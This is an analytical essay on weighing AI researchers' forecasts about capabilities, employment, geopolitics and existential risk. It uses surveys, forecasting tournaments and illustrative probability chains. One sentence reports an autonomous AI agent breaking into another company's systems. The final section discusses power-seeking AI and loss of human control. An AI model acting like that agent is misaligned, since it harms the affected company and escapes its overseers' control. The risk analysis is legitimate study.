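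The experts' forecasts for FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics problems, were also too low. The best AI system scored 19% when they answered, and the median expert expected 75% by 2030. Only 23% of the experts expected a score of at least 90% by then. Those forecasts concerned the first three tiers of the test. By September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on the revised fourth tier, which is the hardest, as QbitAI reported that month in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*

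The median forecast of 60% on the Millennium problems gets a Brier score of 0.16, which looks respectable but doesn't reflect the error in timing. Someone who gives an event a 60% chance of happening within 15 years presumably gives it a very small chance of happening in the first 15 months.

The heads of AI companies, who expected human-level or better AI between 2026 and 2029, were closer than the panel on mathematics. This is a good reason to give more weight to Amodei's forecasts of what AI will be able to do. It isn't evidence about employment, which also depends on employers' decisions, such as whether a law firm stops hiring graduates. It doesn't mean that the whole rapid scenario has arrived either, since that scenario also requires robots that can work in any home.

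Forecasters have started to revise their views. Panel members who answered in February 2026 gave higher chances of rapid progress than respondents to Karger and colleagues' survey, but their economic forecasts were much the same. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, which reports a later wave of the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, repeated a question from the first survey about AI's impact on society by 2040. Repeating a question shows who changes their mind when the evidence changes, one of the habits that distinguished good forecasters in the Good Judgment Project.

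### The gap between tasks and occupations

AI researchers have also forecast the automation of work directly, but their answers to two similar questions differed by decades, which is a reason to treat the forecasts with caution. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. The respondents' combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047. When the question was about every occupation instead of every task, the 50% date was 2116.

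An occupation is a set of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. Slow adoption can't explain the 69-year gap either, because respondents to both questions were told to consider what would be feasible, not what employers would do. When people hear "occupation", they probably think of everything a job involves, perhaps picturing a particular nurse or teacher, instead of a set of tasks.

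The previous survey, from 2022, had put the dates at 2060 for tasks and 2164 for occupations. A year later, after the release of several impressive chatbots, the forecasts were 13 and 48 years earlier. A date that depends so heavily on wording and on the previous year's news deserves little weight in a decision about a career. Frey and Osborne's 47%, which people repeated as a forecast of job losses, also came from a judgement about tasks.

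### Labor data so far

Anthropic's own economists have looked for the job losses that Amodei expects. *Anthropic's head of economics just explained why we haven't seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes a July 2026 essay by Peter McCrory, the company's head of economics. McCrory found no significant effect of AI on the American labor market. Unemployment was 4.2% in June, and it had not risen more among workers whose tasks people often automate with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, than among other workers. He doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment noticeably within a year.

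McCrory and Amodei work for the same company and have the same reasons to praise or play down its products, so LeCun's point about vested interests can't explain why their views differ. McCrory's economic training may explain part of the difference. Their time frames also explain part of it, because McCrory describes the present and the coming year, while Amodei's warning runs to 2030. McCrory also concedes that if AI begins to automate innovation, standard economic models allow for an outcome like the one Amodei fears.

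The clearest warning sign is a fall in employment among young workers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell 13% relative to other workers after generative AI spread. Karger and colleagues compare this with a Danish study by Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard, which found similar declines but no strong link to whether a worker's own employer had adopted AI. Something else, such as weaker demand, may therefore have caused part of the fall. McCrory accepts that hiring of young people in exposed jobs has weakened.

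Other figures for young people look better. Angelo reports that unemployment among Americans aged 20 to 24 fell from 9.2% in September 2025 to 6.4% in March 2026, and that 77% of 2025 graduates found work within three months, up from 63.3% a year before. Neither figure shows what kind of work people found, so a graduate who wanted to be an analyst but became a waiter counts as employed.

Amodei's public position has shifted too, though less than some reports suggest. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath*, describes how Amodei brought up the *Jevons paradox* in May 2026. The paradox comes from the 19th-century observation that more efficient steam engines led people to burn more coal. Similarly, if AI does 90% of a job, workers may do ten times as much of the remaining 10%, and demand may grow to match. But Amodei had already made this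 argument in his January essay, to describe the stage before machines take over nearly everything. He also warned in May that AI is moving faster than earlier technologies and might not leave demand enough time to adjust.

Anthropic has been more careful than its chief executive was in his original warning. In June, the company said in *A policy framework for AI's impact on work* (2026) that some job loss may be an intrinsic result of the technology, but that it can't say how much. In September it published scenarios for three levels of disruption. The headline of Jassem (2026), *How AI could wipe out one in five white-collar jobs*, puts the possible loss at a fifth of white-collar jobs within four years. A set of scenarios is more honest than a single number when nobody knows which one will happen, but it is easier to misquote.

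Forecasters outside the company mostly expect small changes at first. The median forecast on the *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* of Metaculus, a website where volunteers make and score forecasts, was that US employment would be 1% higher by 2027, 0.5% lower by 2030 and 4% lower by 2035. In a 2026 survey by Indeed Hiring Lab, more than 100 economists and labor market experts largely agreed that unemployment would stay fairly low in the near term but were divided about AI.

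The data weaken any claim that mass job losses have already begun, a claim Amodei says he never made. They are only modest evidence about jobs in 2030. If employers are slow to reorganize around a new technology, as LeCun and most economists believe, then both sides should expect the 2026 statistics to show little effect on jobs.

### Economists' own record

LeCun's advice depends on economists being good at this kind of forecast, but their record is mixed. Both the experts in Tetlock's early research and the European Central Bank's professional forecasters struggled to predict economic growth better than simple rules did.

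Economists are especially bad at predicting breaks in a trend. Zidong An, João Tovar Jalles and Prakash Loungani examined 153 recessions in 63 countries between 1992 and 2014. The average private-sector forecast in April of the preceding year predicted only five of them. Mass unemployment from AI would also be a break in a trend, so the fact that economists don't forecast it is weaker evidence against it than it seems.

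Many economists also wrongly assumed that people who lost factory jobs to Chinese imports would soon find others. In 2016 David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson showed that in the worst-hit parts of the United States, wages and labor force participation stayed low for at least a decade. Amodei's worry about a painful transition fits that evidence better than LeCun's reassurance that new jobs emerge.

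Economists, however, found and measured that mistake. Their main advantage over AI researchers is knowing how often occupations have shrunk, how quickly people move between jobs and how long earlier technologies took to spread. Nobody has shown that they make more accurate forecasts about AI and jobs. One economist interviewed by Platformer doubted that mass unemployment was coming but thought the United States was badly unprepared for it and should plan anyway.

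### A weight for each step

The evidence supports giving AI researchers' forecasts a different weight at each step from a new capability to its effect on the economy. Each weight below applies to AI researchers' combined view, and the other forecasters share the remaining weight.

| Step | AI researchers' weight | Who gets the rest |
|---|---|---|
| What AI will be able to do, and when | 0.65 | Superforecasters, and trends in test results |
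| How fast employers adopt it | 0.3 | Economists who study how technology spreads, and managers |
| What happens to jobs | 0.15 | Labor economists |
| What happens to growth | 0.25 | Economists who study growth |

The weight on AI experts' capability forecasts comes from the 2022 tournament, where their forecasts on four tests had an average Brier score of about 0.58, compared with about 0.82 for the superforecasters. The formula for combining two forecasters gives the experts a weight of 0.59 if the two groups' errors were independent and 0.67 if the errors had a correlation of 0.5. Four questions are very few, and the formula assumes that neither group is biased, but both groups' forecasts were too low. After the mathematics results of 2026, it is reasonable to lean towards faster progress than either group forecast in 2025.

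People at AI companies have useful evidence about adoption because they see which customers buy and what they use, but Hinton's forecast about radiologists shows how much an AI researcher can miss about a workplace. Weighting AI experts more or less than economists makes little difference to the adoption forecast, since under rapid AI progress economists expected AI to assist with 62% of work hours in 2050 and AI experts expected 60%.

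AI researchers are outsiders when they forecast employment, and their errors are probably correlated with economists' errors, since both groups would miss the same recession or new law. If the researchers' typical error is 1.25 to 1.5 times as large as the economists' and the correlation is 0.5, their forecast should get a weight between 0.14 and 0.29 in an average of the two. The lower end seems right, because the researchers' forecast date for full automation shifts by 69 years depending on how the question is worded.

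AI researchers' forecasts deserve somewhat more weight on growth, because no economist has observed an economy with AI of this kind and because growth depends partly on whether AI can automate research, which AI researchers understand well. Giving their forecasts a weight of 0.25 raises the growth forecast under rapid progress from 3.5% to about 4%. This raises expected growth by only 0.06 percentage points if the chance of rapid progress is 14%, and by 0.23 points if it is 50%.

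We can apply the same weights to Amodei's warning, taking the question to be whether half of entry-level white-collar jobs will be gone by May 2030. Amodei didn't give probabilities for the steps, so these numbers are only illustrations. Each one assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step | Amodei | Other forecasters | AI researchers' weight | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI can do most of this work in time | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
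| Most employers adopt it by then | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| Half of the jobs disappear as a result | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.29 |

Multiplying the numbers gives 50% for Amodei, about 1% for the other forecasters, and about 6% for the combined forecast. Using the full weights is generous to Amodei, because they are meant for the pooled view of AI researchers, and most researchers in the survey expected far less unemployment than he did.

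If a reader gives Amodei weight only on the first step, the estimate is about 2%. A 2% or 6% chance of losing half of these jobs within four years would still justify better unemployment insurance, but it would not justify telling a student to skip college. The estimate should rise if studies find that entry-level hiring falls mainly at companies that have adopted AI, a link the Danish researchers looked for and did not find.

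## Weighing AI researchers' forecasts about geopolitics

AI researchers who forecast employment can at least watch companies buy and use their products, but they have no similar view of governments. When they forecast that China will pool its chips or that Washington will take over AI development, most of them know about as much as anyone else who follows the news. Physicists who forecast geopolitics after 1945 were in the same position, and enough time has passed to check several of their forecasts.

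### Physicists and the atomic arms race

In June 1945, five weeks before the first atomic test, a committee of scientists in Chicago under the physicist James Franck warned the US government about an arms race. The committee estimated that other countries would need three or four years after the first demonstration of a bomb to overcome the American head start. In the 1946 book *One World or None*, the physicists Frederick Seitz and Hans Bethe estimated that a determined country could build a bomb in about five years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, expected the Soviet Union to take 15 to 20 years.

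The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on August 29, 1949, four years after Hiroshima. That summer, the CIA still thought 1953 was the most likely date. The Soviet bomb was a close copy of the one dropped on Nagasaki, and historians often estimate that designs stolen by spies saved a year or two. Even if the test had come two years later, the physicists' forecasts would have been far closer than Groves's.

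Seitz and Bethe had just helped build the atomic bomb, so they knew which steps were hard and how long each had taken. They also knew that Soviet physicists were good enough to repeat the work. Groves relied more on a low opinion of Soviet industry and on the belief that the Soviet Union had little good uranium. The uranium shortage was real, but Soviet geologists and prisoners found and mined enough ore in Central Asia and Eastern Europe. Seitz and Bethe also didn't have to predict whether Stalin would order a bomb, because their estimate was for a country determined to build one. Stalin made it a national priority within weeks of Hiroshima.

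In December 1960 C. P. Snow, a novelist who had started out as a scientist at Cambridge, told an audience of American scientists that unless governments agreed to restrict nuclear arms, China and several other states would have bombs within six years, and some bombs would go off within ten. He called this a certainty. China did test a bomb in 1964, but nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and no accident has caused a nuclear explosion.

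Snow's forecast was conditional on the nuclear arms race continuing, and it did. The treaties of 1963 and 1968 banned most nuclear tests and limited the spread of the weapons, but the world's stock of warheads still nearly doubled during the 1960s.

Snow argued that if enough countries have enough weapons, accident, folly or madness will eventually set one off. That is true if the yearly risk never gets close to zero, but it doesn't show when. To be 99% sure of an explosion within ten years, Snow needed a yearly risk of about 37%. At that rate, the chance of no explosion in the 15 years before his speech was only one in a thousand. With a yearly risk of 1%, the chance of an explosion over ten years is about 10%. Choosing between 1% and 37% meant judging how well armies guard their weapons and how leaders behave in a crisis, and scientific training helped little with either. The two cases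 resemble Tetlock's results in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts*, where specialists had an advantage on nuclear proliferation but not on borders.

### What AI insiders have forecast

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the essay series *Situational Awareness* in June 2024. In the technical part, he extends trends in computing power and algorithmic efficiency and concludes that AI could plausibly do an AI researcher's job by 2027. In the political part, he forecasts that by 2027 or 2028 the US government will be running a project to build superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, because he thinks the government won't leave anything so dangerous to a startup. He also expects China to make an all-out effort to catch up, partly by stealing American secrets.

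The technical trends have continued, and the mathematical results of 2026 came much sooner than most forecasters expected. The political forecast isn't due yet, but in December 2026 private companies were still building the most advanced American models. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* describes how the government intervened in another way on June 12, when it used export controls to suspend foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5.

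Aschenbrenner's favorite comparison was the Manhattan Project, which makes a government takeover look natural. According to *The US Government's Role In Advanced AI Development*, the government led 78% of past megaprojects, 63% of ambitious science and engineering projects, 57% of projects with both civilian and military uses, 40% of projects on general-purpose technologies and 23% of past AI developments. Advanced AI arguably belongs in all five groups, so the base rate could be anything from 23% to 78%, depending on which group is used. Most government-led projects were consortia or private contracts, so even if the government does lead AI development, the project might look very different from Los Alamos.

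Dario Amodei made a narrower argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. The Chinese company DeepSeek had just released a model that rivaled American ones, and many people concluded that US limits on selling advanced chips to China had failed. Amodei replied that DeepSeek's base model was close to American models seven to ten months older, which was about what one would expect given falling costs. He expected AI smarter than almost all people at almost everything to require millions of chips and to arrive in 2026 or 2027. He thought that if China couldn't get the chips, the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one. In May 2026 his company, Anthropic, made a similar case in *2028*, which calls access to chips the most important ingredient.

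Amodei's estimate of the lag was well within his expertise, and later measurements support a gap of months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, December 2026) puts the best downloadable Chinese model about three months behind the best public American ones. On cybersecurity, the research group Epoch AI put the gap for downloadable models at six to seven months in October. State of AI's *Could China Take The Frontier AI Lead?*, though, cites Stanford's 2026 AI Index for the claim that the performance gap has effectively closed. Whether a temporary lead would last also depends on how Beijing reacts to falling behind. It might spend more on its own chips, steal models, negotiate, or threaten Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced chips. Amodei's work on AI gives him no special insight into that choice.

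Anthropic also competes with DeepSeek, so it gains if Chinese companies can't buy chips. Jensen Huang, who called the export controls a failure in May 2025, has an equally obvious bias in the other direction, since he runs Nvidia, which wants to sell the chips.

### AI 2027 and its predecessor

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, April 2025) is a month-by-month scenario whose stated goal is predictive accuracy. The lead writer, Daniel Kokotajlo, also wrote the 2019 review of the Good Judgment Project discussed above. Team member Eli Lifland ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting site, according to the AI Futures Project, the nonprofit behind the scenario. The scenario therefore comes from AI insiders with measured forecasting skill.

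In the scenario, the best Chinese company is about six months behind the American leader in mid-2026, which was a good forecast. China's leaders then decide to pool the country's chips in one national project. Nardo (2026) points out in *Forecasting alpha is running out* that this hasn't happened. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Z.ai still compete independently.

The mistake matters because the rest of the scenario's race depends on it. The AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* assumes that China has 15% of the world's AI computing power and puts two thirds of it, or 10% of the world total, into the national project. The leading American project would have 15% to 20%, at most twice as much. But by the same estimate DeepSeek had barely 1%, so without the political decision to pool computing power, the leading American company would have at least 15 times as much as DeepSeek. Chinese models have stayed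 within months of American ones anyway, which suggests that the size of the largest single project matters less for catching up than the scenario assumes.

One miss is weak evidence against the team, and the scenario shows only one of many possible futures. But Kokotajlo's earlier forecasts were also more accurate about AI than about its social and political effects. In *What 2026 Looks Like* (2021), which Nardo checks claim by claim, he correctly predicted chatbots, models that write notes to themselves while reasoning, AI agents, and the approximate size of the largest training run of 2024. He also expected a surge of AI propaganda, AI that shifts people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological worlds, and these mostly didn't happen.

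Nardo, a member of the same community, attributes the difference to method. Many technical quantities grow by a roughly constant factor each year, so a forecaster who extrapolates the trend does well even when the result sounds like science fiction. There is no such trend for whether Washington and Beijing will negotiate. The AI Futures Project can also correct its technical forecasts as data come in. It plans quarterly updates, and in one of them Kokotajlo changed his median forecast for the arrival of AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers, moving it from late 2029 to mid-2028. Nardo's impression is that the team's models treat the political response as an outside input.

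### What the expert panel expects governments to do

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which also includes policy researchers, asked about security and geopolitics in its ninth wave, in May and June 2026. One question was when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert and the median superforecaster both gave a 50% chance by 2030, and the experts gave 25% by 2028. The AI experts therefore showed no sign of knowing more about governments than good generalists did. The panel's professions had also made similar forecasts in earlier waves.

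The US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's models two days after the survey closed. The suspension didn't count as the forecast event, because Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggests that the median forecast date was too late. Some forecasters had written that AI companies' voluntary restraint would make government action unnecessary.

Other answers are harder to defend. The median expert gives a roughly 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democracies will turn authoritarian by 2040 if AI progress is rapid. Since the early 1950s, those eight countries have had about 600 country-years of democracy and one clear lapse, India's state of emergency from 1975 to 1977. At that rate, the chance of two or more lapses in the next 14 years is about 1.5%. Rapid AI progress could affect all eight countries at once, so the true figure should be higher, but the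 panel's estimate is about 16 times the historical one. The experts justify their forecast by arguing that AI strengthens surveillance, censorship and repression. Scholars who study how democracies fail are best placed to judge whether better tools of repression have brought down secure democracies before.

### Replies from scholars of international relations

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, disputes the assumption that the country that builds the best AI first will gain the most. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), he compares three industrial revolutions and concludes that countries pulled ahead by spreading a general-purpose technology through their whole economy, which took decades. In the late 19th century, Germany led in chemicals, a new industry, but the United States rose further because it trained many ordinary mechanical engineers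 and put machine tools into factories of every kind. If AI follows this pattern, a few months' lead in models matters much less than how many firms and offices learn to use them.

Ding's evidence comes from three cases, and none involved a technology that could do research on itself. Aschenbrenner, Amodei and Kokotajlo all think AI will speed up AI research, so a small lead will grow. Whether AI can do this is mostly a technical question, and AI researchers' opinions on it deserve a lot of weight, but turning better models into national power is a separate step.

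*AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper by Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), describes a scenario in which AI makes research on detecting submarines ten times faster from 2030. The field would make a century's progress by 2040, before the last of America's planned new missile submarines goes on its first deployment. Yet the security leaders interviewed for the paper often called adoption the decisive factor. Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, compared a military that can't absorb AI to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. None of the interviewees was confident of predicting the outcome.

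Paul Scharre, a security scholar interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez, also describes an "adoption competition" and notes that AI accounts for only about 1% of the US defense budget. But another expert in the field, Ryan Fedasiuk of Georgetown, told the newsletter Faster, Please! that computing power will be central to the contest with China, which is close to Amodei's view.

Vagle (2026), in *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap*, argues that people misread China's capabilities when they fear that a slower American pace would let China win the AI race. The title refers to the late 1950s, when American politicians and many intelligence officials believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles. By 1961, satellite photographs had shown that it had only a handful. The comparison is also a reason for caution about specialists' forecasts, since the people who misjudged Soviet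 missiles were often professionals with secret information.

### Strategists who forecast AI

Foreign policy experts also make forecasts about AI, which is outside their field. The Atlantic Council's *Global Foresight 2036* surveyed 447 strategists and forecasting practitioners from 72 countries in November and December 2025. They expected AI to match or surpass human abilities by 2036, and were almost evenly split on who will lead in technology, with 47% naming the United States and 44% China. Neither forecast should carry much weight, because a career in diplomacy or defense is poor preparation for judging AI progress or technological leadership.

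These strategists were also outsiders on economics. Most (58%) expected China to be the world's top economic power by 2036. Two of the Atlantic Council's own economists, Josh Lipsky and Jessie Yin, wrote in the same publication that this was very likely wrong. The American economy was $10 trillion larger than China's in 2024, and at 2025 growth rates China would not pass it until 2041.

Even the strategists' answers on the questions closest to their work need careful reading. Seventy percent of them agreed that China will try to take Taiwan by force within ten years, but that doesn't mean they put the chance of an attack at 70%. If those who agreed thought the chance was 55% and everyone else thought it was 20%, the average would be below 45%. The share who agreed was 50% two years earlier, a large change in a short time for a forecast about a whole decade. The Stimson Center's *Top Ten Global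 Risks* for 2026 does not include Taiwan. That is compatible with the strategists' view, since even a 70% chance over ten years, spread evenly, is only about 11% a year.

Writers on AI also need to estimate the probability of a war over Taiwan, because a war would interrupt the supply of chips. The post *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* handles this well. Its writer admits to not being a China expert, defers to people who are, and criticizes AI forecasters for assuming that any war over Taiwan would be largely about AI.

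The Council on Foreign Relations' *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* (July 2026) surveyed more than 350 foreign policy experts who had some knowledge of AI or related subjects. They largely agreed about governance, with more than 80% expecting the world's rules for AI to be more fragmented than coherent in 2035, though their agreement doesn't prove they are right. They were split over technology. About 46% expected only two or three actors to be able to build the most advanced models, 54% expected dozens, and only 10% placed themselves near the middle. The Council suggests that they may disagree about whether models will keep improving with more computing power, which is a question for AI researchers.

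Outsiders' views on AI also go out of date quickly. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* collected answers from April 30 to July 15, 2026. Mariami Tkeshelashvili, who works on the survey, notes that it closed just before an autonomous OpenAI agent broke into another company's systems, and that a lot has happened since.

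### Will export controls put China a year behind?

Suppose a reader wants to estimate the chance that export controls will leave the best public Chinese model at least a year behind the best public American one at the end of 2028. The measured gap in late 2026 is about three to seven months, so the controls would have to widen it considerably. The word "public" matters because American companies sometimes hold models back, as Anthropic did with Mythos, and the gap between unreleased models may be wider.

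The probabilities below are illustrations. Each assumes that the steps above it have happened.

| Step, by the end of 2028 | Whose forecast to use | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Controls keep most advanced American chips from Chinese labs, whether bought, smuggled or rented abroad | Superforecasters and specialists in trade policy | 0.40 |
| Chinese chips don't make up the shortage | Semiconductor engineers and industry analysts | 0.75 |
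| The shortage puts the best Chinese model a year behind | AI researchers | 0.30 |

The first step depends on politics. The US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip to China in April 2025, reversed that within months, and in December agreed to let it sell the more powerful H200. Forecasting platforms cover policy changes like these. In mid-December 2025, the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Forecasted Questions* showed a 9% chance of new or expanded controls on chips, cloud access or models before the end of the year, based on only 23 forecasts.

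Crowds forecast near-term events better than they answer big questions. Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future* (2020) describes how the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown split scenarios about US–China tension into observable measures, such as the level of trade between the two countries. CSET's *Future Indices* reports that its researchers then compared the crowd's forecasts with past trends to see where the crowd expected a trend to break. For export controls, a similar measure could be the number of chip licenses the government grants each quarter.

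AI systems are another source for this step. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that they now equal or beat the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but that their skill at conditional forecasts is still an open problem. The second and third steps are both conditional forecasts.

For the third step, AI researchers are the right people to ask because they know how much computing power a given model needs and how quickly a follower can copy it. Their forecasts still need checking against results. The expert panel's median forecast for one hard programming test was 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that an OpenAI model scored 33% soon after the survey closed. The illustration uses only 0.30 because Chinese labs have stayed within months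 of the leaders despite the controls that began in 2022.

The first two steps give a 30% chance of a lasting shortage. If there is no shortage, suppose the chance of a year's gap is 5%, for instance because American labs make a discovery and keep it secret. The forecast is then 0.30 × 0.30 + 0.70 × 0.05, or about 13%. (The 5% would not be the controls' doing, so the chance that the controls cause the gap is nearer 9%.)

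An insider who expects the controls to hold (0.8) and a shortage to be crippling (0.6) would get 38%. A reader who accepts only the technical opinion, about the shortage, would get about 22%. An AI researcher's forecast of what governments will do deserves a weight of perhaps 0.1 in an average with forecasts from superforecasters and trade specialists, which would raise the probability that the controls hold only from 0.40 to 0.44.

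Whether the controls will leave the United States safer also depends on how Beijing would respond if it fell a year behind. Nobody has a scored forecasting record on that question, but scholars who study how rising powers have reacted to embargoes can at least supply comparable cases, such as Japan's decision to go to war after the United States cut off its oil in 1941.

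## Weighing AI researchers' forecasts about catastrophic risk

Someone forecasting how Beijing will react to an embargo can look up how other governments have reacted, but there are no earlier cases to consult when forecasting whether AI will kill a large part of humanity. The base rate of zero proves little, since the base rate of nuclear attacks was also zero in 1944.

*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) identifies two further obstacles, which are that forecasters learn very slowly whether they were right and that it is hard to find near-term events that indicate what will happen in the long run. Without quick feedback, no profession can have learned to forecast existential catastrophes by practice. None has a scored record of such forecasts either, so a reader can't use past errors to calculate how much weight a profession's forecasts should get.

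### Whether machine learning is the right field

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest honor in computing, for their work on neural networks. Hinton and Bengio argue that intelligent machines could endanger civilization, while LeCun puts the chance of an *existential catastrophe* from AI, roughly human extinction or a permanent collapse, below 1%. The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts it at 99%. The disagreement among these four suggests that eminence in machine learning is not enough to answer the question.

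Yampolskiy argues that most AI researchers are experts on one branch of AI and not on AI's dangers, just as a software developer may know little about cybersecurity. For *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) emailed 1,090 people, mostly researchers who had published machine-learning papers. The 111 who took part rated their familiarity with ideas from ordinary machine learning and from AI safety research.

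A third of the researchers had never heard of, or knew only the name of, the *alignment problem*, the challenge of making AI reliably pursue human values and interests. The share was 63% for *instrumental convergence*, the tendency of agents with different goals to seek the same things, such as their own survival, and only 2% for logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

People who knew less about safety research worried less. Among those who knew a fair amount about *scalable oversight*, meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off an AI that misbehaves, compared with 41% of the rest. Field suggests that much skepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the research.

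Field's evidence is too thin for that. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking that people overstate the risks was only −0.23, and people who are already worried have more reason to read about the danger. Participants' opinions hardly changed after Field gave them a short passage to read, in most cases a warning about AI or other technologies. He also had very few safety researchers, almost certainly seven, since each of the nine average ratings he gives for them is a multiple of one seventh.

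Knowing a field's vocabulary doesn't show that the field is right, and people can reasonably doubt a horoscope without learning the terms of astrology. But Ballantyne's test for expertise is whether someone has enough of the relevant evidence and can interpret it, and a researcher who has never encountered the main arguments for danger fails that test. Forecasting catastrophic risk from AI therefore falls only partly within a machine-learning researcher's field. The researcher's credential counts for more if they can state the best argument against their own view.

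### The steps to a catastrophe

For AI to kill a large part of humanity, it has to become capable enough, something has to turn it to harmful ends, defenses have to fail, and the harm has to reach an enormous number of people. The table matches these steps to some of the arguments that teams made in the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, as summarized by Rose Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute.

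| Step | Who knows most about it | Reason to expect it | Reason to doubt it |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becomes capable enough | Machine-learning researchers | Progress has been faster than forecasters predicted | Current methods may need another breakthrough |
| AI develops harmful goals, or people misuse it | AI safety researchers on goals, and specialists in weapons and terrorism on misuse | Safety research is advancing more slowly than AI | Safety research is growing, and AI may help with it |
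| Defenses fail | Specialists in security, public health and government | People will give AI control of critical systems because it is efficient | Governments will regulate AI, and armies would fight back |
| Hundreds of millions die, or nearly everyone | Epidemiologists and experts on nuclear and biological weapons | AI could use engineered diseases, nuclear weapons or something new | Many people live in remote places that AI would have little reason to attack |

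AI researchers' credentials apply to the first step and to the part of the second that concerns an AI's goals. An AI researcher who says that an engineered disease would kill everyone is making a claim about epidemiology, which is outside their field. But the other specialists' experience also applies only partly. A general knows how human enemies behave, but nobody has fought an opponent much more intelligent than people, so the specialists' experience counts for less the more capable the AI is assumed to be.

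The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith estimated the probability of each step in a similar chain for AI systems that seek power, by 2070. He gave a 65% chance that such systems would become feasible and an 80% chance of strong incentives to build them. He gave a 40% chance that safe versions would be much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive, and a 65% chance that some would then seek power in ways that do enormous damage. These multiply to about 14%. Including further steps on whether people would permanently lose control lowered his estimate to 5%, though he later raised it to more than 10%.

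Among the probabilities Carlsmith multiplies, AI researchers know most about his 65% for feasibility and his 40% for the difficulty of safe design. A reader who raised both to 100% because an AI researcher said so would go from Carlsmith's overall estimate of 5% to just under 20%. Getting much higher requires strong opinions about companies' incentives and about whether people could regain control. Carlsmith also leaves out deliberate misuse, so the total risk from AI should be higher than his method gives for any set of beliefs.

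### The tournament's forecasts for 2100

The tournament's participants answered the near-term questions that the Forecasting Research Institute has since scored, and they also forecast disasters by 2100. A catastrophe meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction meant a population below 5,000. The table gives each group's median.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
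|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 12% | 2.13% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

The first two rows come from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* and cover experts on all the tournament's subjects. Hadshar's figures for AI come from about 30 AI experts. Experts and superforecasters were furthest apart on AI and closest on nuclear war. Superforecasters thought nuclear weapons were almost twice as likely as AI to cause a catastrophe, but that AI was about five times as likely as nuclear weapons to cause extinction.

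Few participants changed their minds, even after months of debate. Disagreement about when powerful AI will arrive explains only part of the gap between the experts and the superforecasters. In a survey after the tournament, the organizers asked participants to assume that *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), defined roughly as cheap AI that can fully replace human labor, would exist by 2070. Under that assumption, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 rose from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts' rose from 2% to 6%, leaving the experts' figure six times as high.

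Superforecasters today should probably give a higher chance of extinction from AI by 2100 than they did in 2022. In spring 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute, superforecasters on its expert panel gave an 80% chance that most panelists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and their median date for this was 2047. If AGI by 2070 is at least 60% likely, and the 2022 group was right that the chance of extinction would then be 1%, the overall chance of extinction from AI by 2100 is at least 0.6%. This estimate is rough because the definitions and the forecasters differed between 2022 and 2026.

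Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pandemics and nuclear war. Their AI estimates may therefore partly reflect a general belief that the world is fragile, which a machine-learning credential doesn't support.

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, attribute the stalemate to people looking for evidence that confirms what they already think, which is easier when no result will soon prove them wrong. They note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and overestimated how worried others were. This fits their explanation, but it also fits a sincere belief that AI will be dangerous only once it is much more capable, so it doesn't show that the worried participants were reasoning badly.

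### Why better short-run forecasts don't settle it

Superforecasters have a record on world affairs, and AI experts gave better forecasts of AI's test results, so each group has a claim to be the better judge. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy on the 38 settled near-term questions and estimates of the various risks by 2100 were all close to zero.

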